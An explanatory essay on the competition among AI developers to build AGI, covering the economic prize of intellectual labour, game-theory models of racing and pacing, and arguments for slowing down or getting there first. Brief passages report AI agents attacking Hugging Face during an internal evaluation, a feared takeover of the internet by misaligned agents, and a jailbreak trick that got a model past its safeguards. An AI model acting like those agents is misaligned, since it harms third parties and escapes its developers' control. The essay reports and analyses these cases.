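# The race to build artificial general intelligence and to own intellectual labour

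## What developers are racing for

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that could do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in a discussion of fully automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it around 2002. At that time, AGI interested a small group of academics. Several of the world's largest companies now say they are trying to build it.

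Much of the public dispute involves one argument about those companies. According to this argument, whoever builds AGI first will own the work that educated people now do for a living, and a prize that large makes every competitor hurry, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means death on an enormous scale or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Some informed people accept the whole argument, some accept half of it, and some think it describes nothing real.

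### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them.

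The DeepMind scale compares machines with people on tasks, whether or not anyone would pay to have them done. "Smarter than humans" doesn't specify a test. Under the charter's definition, the test is whether a machine does most paid work better than people do. A machine that passed could replace the employee in most jobs, which makes labour income the prize. The salaries that employers pay today therefore give a first, crude estimate of what they might pay for the machine.

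OpenAI does not draw that conclusion in its charter, which gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The definition also leaves unclear whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or dollars, and it omits cost, so a system could outperform a bookkeeper and still be more expensive to use.

### What it would mean to own intellectual labour

If a software company sells a better tool to an accounting firm with ten bookkeepers, the firm pays for a subscription and still pays ten salaries, or perhaps eight. If an AI company sells it the finished accounts instead, the firm needs no bookkeepers, and the money it spends on accounts goes to whoever owns the model and the computers that run it. Owning intellectual labour means controlling the AI systems that do most office, professional and research work, and keeping much of the income that now goes to the people who do it. A developer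 could control the systems without keeping that income if rivals sold the same work at cost.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thinks this prize explains the race. In Keep the Future Human, he grants that most companies are honest about wanting to raise productivity and make profits, but says they avoid discussing a third motive in public, which is that AGI can "directly, one-for-one, replace workers". AI well short of AGI can make workers faster, so in his view only replacement explains why investors want AGI. He also says that an office worker will not spend thousands of dollars a year on a productivity tool, but that her employer will spend thousands to replace her.

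Aguirre offers OpenAI's definition as support. The definition shows that the company measures its goal against paid work, but not that it intends to put workers out of their jobs.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, makes a similar argument in stronger terms. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the companies are racing to build an AI that can do "all the cognitive labor", in the belief that whoever builds it first can "own the world economy". He argued that an advance in general intelligence, unlike one in rocketry, would speed up every other field that depends on thinking, as well as AI research itself. In his account, the companies therefore aim to automate AI research first, because a company that could run a hundred million artificial researchers would expect to leave its rivals behind.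 He said the companies' leaders are also driven by fear. Each believes that if he holds back, somebody with worse values will build the technology first, and he considers lost jobs and security risks small by comparison.

The evidence for these private beliefs is hearsay, though it may be accurate. Harris said that many of the people at the top of the laboratories are his friends. His interviewer, Steven Bartlett, added remarks by the head of a large AI company, which he had heard from a trusted acquaintance. Harris also wrongly told Bartlett that OpenAI's mission statement is to replace all forms of human economic labour. OpenAI's public charter contains no such sentence.

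His account also has an internal difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that AI will do all of the economy's cognitive labour "for less than minimum wage". If a developer sells a lawyer's work at that price, most of what the lawyer used to earn stays with her former clients instead of going to the developer.

The companies' own language is more careful, and the best source for it is the prospectuses they file before selling shares to the public, because American law penalises misleading statements there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed one in October 2026 that valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year and described the company's near-term opportunity as making those workers "meaningfully more productive". Anvee Bhutani and Nate Rattner pointed out in Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion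 Market Opportunity* that such a figure is not a sales forecast, and that Anthropic had measured its market by the value of work AI could perform instead of by any existing product. The prospectus also described the capability to reason, analyse, decide and create as "producible at scale and accessible on demand", in a passage that The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* quotes. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth, restated the opportunity as increasing the productivity of knowledge workers "(or replacing them)".

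Most of the disagreement is about the words in those brackets. Anthropic measures its opportunity by the value of human work and says that it will increase that value. Critics and at least some people who advise investors, who use the words "own" and "replace", think that a company that measures its opportunity this way will end up selling substitutes for human work.

### The competitors and their stated goals

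Five American companies lead the field in late 2026, and all of them describe their purpose in generous terms. OpenAI still has its charter, but in *Our principles* its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), gave the goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) read his text as a shift of emphasis from AGI towards the question of who holds power. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, gives its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted the phrase 42 times in the company's prospectus, alongside a warning that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society".

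Harris recalls that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used to say that one should first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, speaks of understanding the "true nature of the universe". SpaceX presented AI to investors as a $26.5 trillion opportunity, most of it in applications for businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Chinese developers come behind these five, including DeepSeek, which publishes its models' trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them.

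None of these stated goals includes beating anyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, OpenAI asked for a market with room for many successful developers and rejected the picture of a race with a "sole winner". In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) wrote that the parties dislike the word "race" in public, "but come on. It's a race." He was less sure where the finish line is, and listed AGI, AI that improves itself, talent, the best models and the best test scores as possibilities.

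### The argument in four steps

1. Developers are racing. Each goes faster than it would choose to if its rivals were not there.
2. The prize is control of intellectual labour, and the power that follows from it.
3. Each competitor bears only part of the risk that it creates.
4. So the race brings more risk than the competitors would choose if they could decide together.

Step one is a claim about what the companies would do without rivals. Speed alone does not establish it, because a company with no rivals might also hurry to get revenue or find cures. Better evidence comes from companies that name their rivals as their reason for hurrying. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as an admission that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails.

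Step two of the argument requires only that the competitors believe the prize is real. Aguirre thinks they are mistaken, because he believes no company or state will be able to control AGI once it has built it.

Step three rests on an externality, a harm that an actor's choice imposes on others and that the actor does not count. Suppose hurrying would earn a company an extra $100 billion and raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the company counts only its own losses, it will hurry unless the catastrophe would cost it more than $10 trillion. But shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth, and Anthropic was aiming for a value of about $1.5 trillion at its share offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. This calculation overstates the incentive to hurry in one respect, because the people who run these companies would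 die in the catastrophe too, and they may care about that more than shareholders' losses would suggest.

In step four, "risk" could mean either the hazard or the total risk. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a year over ten years gives a total risk of about 9.6%. If racing doubles the hazard to 2% a year but halves the dangerous period to five years, the total risk is still about 9.6%. So going faster does not by itself make a catastrophe more likely. The argument needs another premise, usually that developers in a hurry skip precautions they would otherwise have taken.

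### Two games

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and much of the later debate relies on two of their simplest games. In the versions here, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or to pace themselves, which means developing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work keeps up. Each cell of the tables lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

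In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both paced. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Promises to pace don't change it, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

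In a coordination game, each side prefers restraint if, and only if, the other also shows it:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by pacing if B paces and racing if B races, so the game has two equilibria, a careful one where both pace and a reckless one where both race. Which one they reach depends on whether each trusts the other to pace. If we treat the numbers as real amounts, A should pace whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to pace.

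The tables differ only in whether a developer would rather overtake a careful rival or arrive safely alongside it. A bigger prize or a larger externality makes the race more like a prisoner's dilemma, while a developer's fear for its own survival makes it more like a coordination game.

Real developers' statements suggest that they are in the coordination game. OpenAI wrote in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, and it asked for shared ones. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same requests, since it also gains from its rival's restraint, so they are weak evidence of which game developers are in. A clause in OpenAI's charter is stronger evidence,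 at least on paper. OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, typically when that project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A company would have reason to keep that promise only if it preferred a safe, shared arrival at AGI to winning at greater risk.

### Where the four positions part

People who hold that the race makes catastrophe likelier accept all four steps, sometimes with Aguirre's proviso that the prize is an illusion.

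Those who argue for building AGI first accept that there is a race and that the prize is enormous. They dispute step four, which compares the race with a joint decision. They think no such decision is available, because a hostile state or a less careful company would carry on regardless, so they compare winning the race with losing it.

Defenders of competition dispute steps two and three. They say competition keeps any one company from holding the prize and spreads the gains among customers. They also argue that lawsuits and lost business make developers pay for much of the harm they do. OpenAI makes part of this argument when it writes that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

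The remaining position rejects step one, holding that companies compete for customers and capital as they always have, and that AGI is a distant prospect or a slogan. In GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer objected that owning the world economy is a very long-term aim for firms that have to raise their next round of funding. Harris answered that short-term competition serves the long-term aim, because an impressive model attracts users, users attract investment, and investment buys the chips and staff for the next model. He may be right, but a company with no interest in AGI would behave in much the same way. The two men agreed that China puts its effort mainly into using AI in factories and medicine, which fits poorly with the idea of a two-country race to AGI.

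Doctorow (2026) offers a more suspicious version in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*. He argues that the big American AI companies fear their competition, not their products, and would like to stop fighting one another and be protected from China. If he is right, their appeals for a common slowdown are attempts to escape competition, and neither payoff table describes what they want.

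## The case that the race makes catastrophe likelier

Safety work takes time, and while one developer tests a new AI model, finds out why it misbehaves and corrects it, a rival can release its own model and win the customers. The developer that waits bears the loss alone, while the harm from hurrying falls on everyone, so each developer moves faster than it thinks wise. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, calls the result a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He wrote this in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed.

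The argument works even if every developer means well. As an invented example, suppose five companies are about to build equally powerful models, each with an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and six months of extra safety work would halve a model's risk. If nobody does the extra work, the total risk is about 14.1%, and if everyone does, it falls to 7.3%. If one company does it alone, the total falls only to 12.8%, and its four rivals gain a six-month lead. Even that small reduction may vanish if the company's customers and researchers leave for a less careful rival.

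The heads of two leading developers described their own position in much this way at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked one of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he replied. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if the others paused, so his answer fits a coordination game instead. He gave up nothing by saying so, however, because nobody had offered him such a pause.

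He also shared a stage there with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would require coordination. Amodei, who thought AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, said he wished they had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work it out if they were the only competitors.

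Amodei wished for more time but did not go as far as Hassabis, who said he would support a pause. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked him to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included everybody.

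### Three routes from racing to catastrophe

Speed alone does not raise the total risk, so people who hold this position have to say which precautions a hurried developer drops.

A race puts pressure on developers to shorten testing before release, because a finished model could be earning money during each week they spend testing it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the employees' statement that new models would soon raise the stakes every couple of weeks, and that international competition could make margins for error "increasingly small". But longer testing before release would not address some dangers, such as harm that models do during the testing itself. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, according to The Decoder's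 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Racing also leaves less time for alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Researchers can't do all of this work in advance, because some faults appear only in sufficiently capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites this to explain why he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models then were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

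If alignment research advances in proportion to the months people spend working on models of a given strength, a developer that halves the time between generations halves what it can learn from each. That premise may not hold if AI does much of the safety research, as AI companies hope, because faster progress in models might then speed up safety work too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous" and doubts that they will deliver alignment in a year or two.

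Testing and research help little if a developer won't act on the results, and competition also makes developers less willing to stop after a warning. They have the most to lose by stopping when a rival is close behind. Warnings are usually ambiguous, so a company that wants to carry on can find a reason to. Amodei names two such reasons in the Hugging Face case, that nobody was hurt and that it looks like one company's failure. He thinks every leading developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

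Jacob Coxon gave the best-known testimony about this unwillingness to stop. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he left Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Fortune reported. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.

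According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, replied that Coxon was right about what people inside believe. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

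Developers sometimes stop, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company can build it safely now, or how it would find out that it couldn't.

### What the holders ask for

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for the least. It calls on the US government to back international work on technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It seeks the ability to slow down later and does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Amodei signed it, as did Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

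In their published comments, they agree on little else. Gao wants coordination to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The Decoder reports that he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thinks that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines values the statement for establishing common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

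thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admires the wording because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The same wording limits what the 1,386 names can prove. They are good evidence that many insiders feel competitive pressure and expect automated AI research soon, but not that 1,386 insiders think the companies are already going too fast.

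Amodei does think so. His essay of 12 September gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a stronger group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

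1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

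Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, does not mean halting training. The second step, coordination between rival laboratories, runs into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Amodei asked for a waiver so that the laboratories could discuss joint limits. Coordinating with Hassabis was evidently harder than Amodei had suggested at Davos.

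His rivals replied warmly within two days. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators on the same terms, but he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and warned against control by "a handful of entities". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In the replies collected in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, no one committed to a particular speed limit. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would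 allow more testing before release but do little to prevent an accident at the developer itself.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try 14 days voluntarily. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI will advance, welcomed the idea in a post the next day but estimated that it would delay progress only slightly. In the group's model, the longer waiting period delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up throughout, by about two weeks. He stresses that the uncertainty is high.

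Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He and Amodei differ mainly over how long alignment will take. If one or two years are enough, the United States might use part of its lead for safety work and still stay ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. His pause is also conditional, because if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

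Aguirre would prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence, not just delay it, and have developers build other kinds of AI instead.

### Whether the leaders are protecting their lead

When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was by many accounts ahead of OpenAI. A slowdown that bound everyone would tend to preserve that lead. Dave Karpf, who often analyses technology executives' manifestos, accepts that the race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei's company is winning it, and in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share offering.

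Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that established companies can afford heavy regulation and newcomers can't. It also points out that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, has a funder co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The investor David Sacks asked why the companies needed the government, since the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it.

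If Sacks means that each company should stop by itself, people who make this case reply with their original argument, that a company that stops alone loses its place and barely reduces the risk. If he means that the companies should agree among themselves, Amodei answers that antitrust law is an obstacle. Altman's willingness to start without an antitrust exemption makes that answer look weaker, at least for shared safety standards.

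People who hold this view can point to Coxon as evidence that the warnings aren't self-interested. He told Axios that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes him a credible witness to what people in the laboratories believe, though it doesn't make those beliefs correct. Amodei wants rules that bind Anthropic as well, and thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for the harm they cause. That would be an odd position for someone who only wanted to shelter his company, although a large company can survive lawsuits that would ruin a small one.

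Amodei could be right that racing adds risk even if he is protecting his lead. His interests matter more to the question of who writes and enforces the limits. Karpf would go further there than Amodei's voluntary first step. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

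## The case for getting there first

Other people conclude from the same competition that the careful side should win it. A careful developer that stops leaves the work to less careful rivals and loses its say in how they do it. If it stays ahead, it can slow down when the work becomes most dangerous and set terms for those behind it.

This argument assumes that somebody will build AGI whatever the careful side does. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent the technology, someone sooner or later will. But "sooner or later" could mean in thirty years, and the argument holds only if a rival would build AGI at nearly the same time as the careful side would have. That is plausible if any one of the five leading companies stands aside. It is less clear if the United States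 as a whole does, since all five are American.

### A careful company at the frontier

Among the companies, Anthropic has made this argument most fully. In a passage that the Hacker News user kouteiheika copied into a comment, it calls its existence a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reasons. One is that some dangers appear only in sufficiently capable models, as Amodei still argued in 2026. Another is that some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods behave as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them will be able to prove it.

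These are reasons to have access to large models, but even a company a few months behind the leader could have that access and do much of the same research. The stronger reason to stay at the frontier is influence, because governments and rivals have less cause to listen to a company whose models nobody uses.

Amodei hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a safety practice, customers and employees come to expect it, and rivals copy it so as not to look careless. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only reason. Altman's promise in September 2026 to match Anthropic's outside evaluators is a clearer case of copying.

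Neither practice slows a developer much. Rivals have much less reason to copy a six-month delay, and Anthropic itself loosened its safety policy in 2026.

Anthropic admitted in 2023 that its strategy involved a trade-off, since safety research on frontier models could speed up the dangerous technology it was meant to make safe. The company had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. The delay showed real restraint, but it lasted only until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

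The software designer Andy Matuschak, in his note *Anthropic*, found the rationale unpersuasive because it left out incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would gain enormously by going faster, and that a company promising to resist this owed readers an explanation of how. He also saw no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to the company's safety work. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a later allegation that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that they would not push the frontier, and then released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that the company described as advancing it.

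### A lead for the United States

The best-known case for a national lead is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own, using weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If AI systems did the military research, decades of progress might take a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. A dictator with that lead could also stay in power indefinitely, he argues, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and prefers democracy because it lets people correct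 their mistakes.

His safety plan also depends on the lead. A country two years ahead could use some of that time for safety, for example by stopping for six months while AI was rapidly improving AI, or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. A country two months ahead would have no time to spare and would almost certainly rush. He therefore regards a tight race as the most dangerous situation, and complained that American laboratories were losing their lead through security so poor that China could steal their methods or a finished model.

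He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments took the danger seriously, they would also know that a lead of a few months might decide the race, and a country that cheated could win before anyone caught up. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable, in his view, because each side kept thousands of weapons and gained little by cheating. He thinks the United States should offer China a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and stay out of China's internal affairs, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. But China would have to trust a promise from a country it could no longer resist.

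Amodei proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI and use it as both a threat and an inducement. As quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the threat was "robust military superiority" and the inducement was an offer to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support.

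Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) recommends that democracies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. American models were, by its account, at least several months ahead at the time. The company argued that a neck-and-neck race would weaken developers' testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. It recommends enforcing export controls on advanced chips more strictly and stopping what it calls distillation attacks, in which a developer collects the outputs of another company's model in bulk to reproduce that model's abilities.

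If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers stay close by using American chips and copying American models, an American slowdown would narrow the lead less than it might seem, because the Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too.

The US government wants the lead for somewhat different reasons. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. The plan compares this with the space race. The White House summary lists less regulation, more data centres, exports to allies, and research into how models work internally and how to evaluate them better. Aschenbrenner was prepared to give up some speed for safety research, while the plan pursues it alongside faster development.

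President Trump rejected any slowdown in AI development in September 2026. The day after Amodei called for pacing, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help to address the risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. On 14 September he called the companies' warnings "a hoax", as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. He held to that position in November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

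Trump and Aschenbrenner both want America to be ahead, but a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to give up some of it. On this point, Amodei's pacing proposal is closer to Aschenbrenner's reasoning than Trump's policy is.

### When racing would lower the risk

The company and national versions of the argument rest on the same comparison. Racing lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if

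p × (risk if the careless side wins − risk if the careful side wins) > risk added by making everyone faster

where p is the extra chance that racing makes the careful side win.

Suppose the careful side has a 50% chance of winning if it doesn't race and 70% if it does, so that p is 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if the careless side wins and 20% if the careful side wins. Without racing, the total risk is 25%. Racing lowers it by 2 points, to 23%, because the careful side wins more often. But if the extra speed adds 3 points whoever wins, the total is 26%, and the careful side would have done better not to race.

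The answer changes with the numbers, all of them invented:

| | p | Risk if careless side wins | Risk if careful side wins | Added risk | Total without racing | Total with racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small difference between sides** | 0.2 | 30% | 20% | 3 points | 25% | 26% |
| **Large difference between sides** | 0.4 | 40% | 10% | 3 points | 25% | 16% |
| **Careful side wins narrowly** | 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 6 points | 37.5% | 41.5% |

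Racing is clearly right in the second row. The third row shows Aschenbrenner's two-month lead, where the careful side wins but has no time to take precautions. Its victory is therefore nearly as dangerous as its rival's would be, and the close race has added more risk before either side wins. Someone who accepts his reasoning should therefore want to know how large a lead racing would produce before deciding to race.

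The case for racing also depends on how hard alignment is. In 2023 Anthropic described three possibilities: existing safety methods are largely sufficient, alignment takes a great deal of work but can succeed, or it is essentially impossible. Either winner will probably be safe if alignment is easy, and neither will be if it is impossible, so the case for racing is strongest in between, where careful work decides the outcome. In the worst case, Anthropic says it would raise the alarm and help direct the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI.

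Export controls can improve the careful side's odds by slowing its rival without making anyone faster, so they are easier to defend than a sprint. They may still add danger if China believes it is about to lose for good. *Please don't win the AI race* argues that if an American superintelligence would be able to cancel out China's nuclear weapons, Beijing would be driven to extreme measures before that superintelligence was finished. Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. A company trying to overtake another faces no comparable danger.

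People who fear a Chinese victory would object that the inequality leaves out much of what they fear. It would not count a permanent dictatorship with perfect control of its AI as a catastrophe, since a human would still be in charge. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* considers the value of a future run by the Chinese Communist Party separately from how a Chinese lead would affect the chances of war and AI takeover. It allows that such a future might give most beings reasonable welfare, while losing the much greater value that continued moral progress could bring.

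Counting the risk of dictatorship can reverse the answer. In the first row of the table, suppose a victory for the careless side also brought a 20% chance of permanent dictatorship, and that such a dictatorship would be half as bad as a catastrophe. The difference between the two winners then grows from 10 points to 20, and the gain from racing grows from 2 to 4, which exceeds the 3 points of added risk. So a person could reasonably favour racing while agreeing that it makes catastrophe more likely.

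### Every side can think it is the careful one

The main objection to this argument is that every competitor can make it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. People who then lost confidence in OpenAI left and founded Anthropic. Governments make the argument too. Chinese officials describe the United States, with its largely unchecked private companies, as the threat to the global order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

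Suppose two sides, A and B, both accept the numbers in the second row of the table, and each believes that it is the careful one. Racing alone raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. If both race, their chances return to 50% and each has added 3 points of risk. The table below gives the total risk as A estimates it, then as B does, so lower numbers are better:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
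| **A paces** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 16% |
| **A races** | 16%, 40% | 31%, 31% |

Each side estimates that racing will reduce the risk of catastrophe, whatever the other does. So both race, and both then put the risk at 31%, when they would have put it at 25% if neither raced. Their confidence in their own carefulness is enough to create this prisoner's dilemma, even though both care only about preventing a catastrophe.

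People who favour racing reply that one side may be less careful than the other even if both feel equally careful, and that outsiders can check this. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

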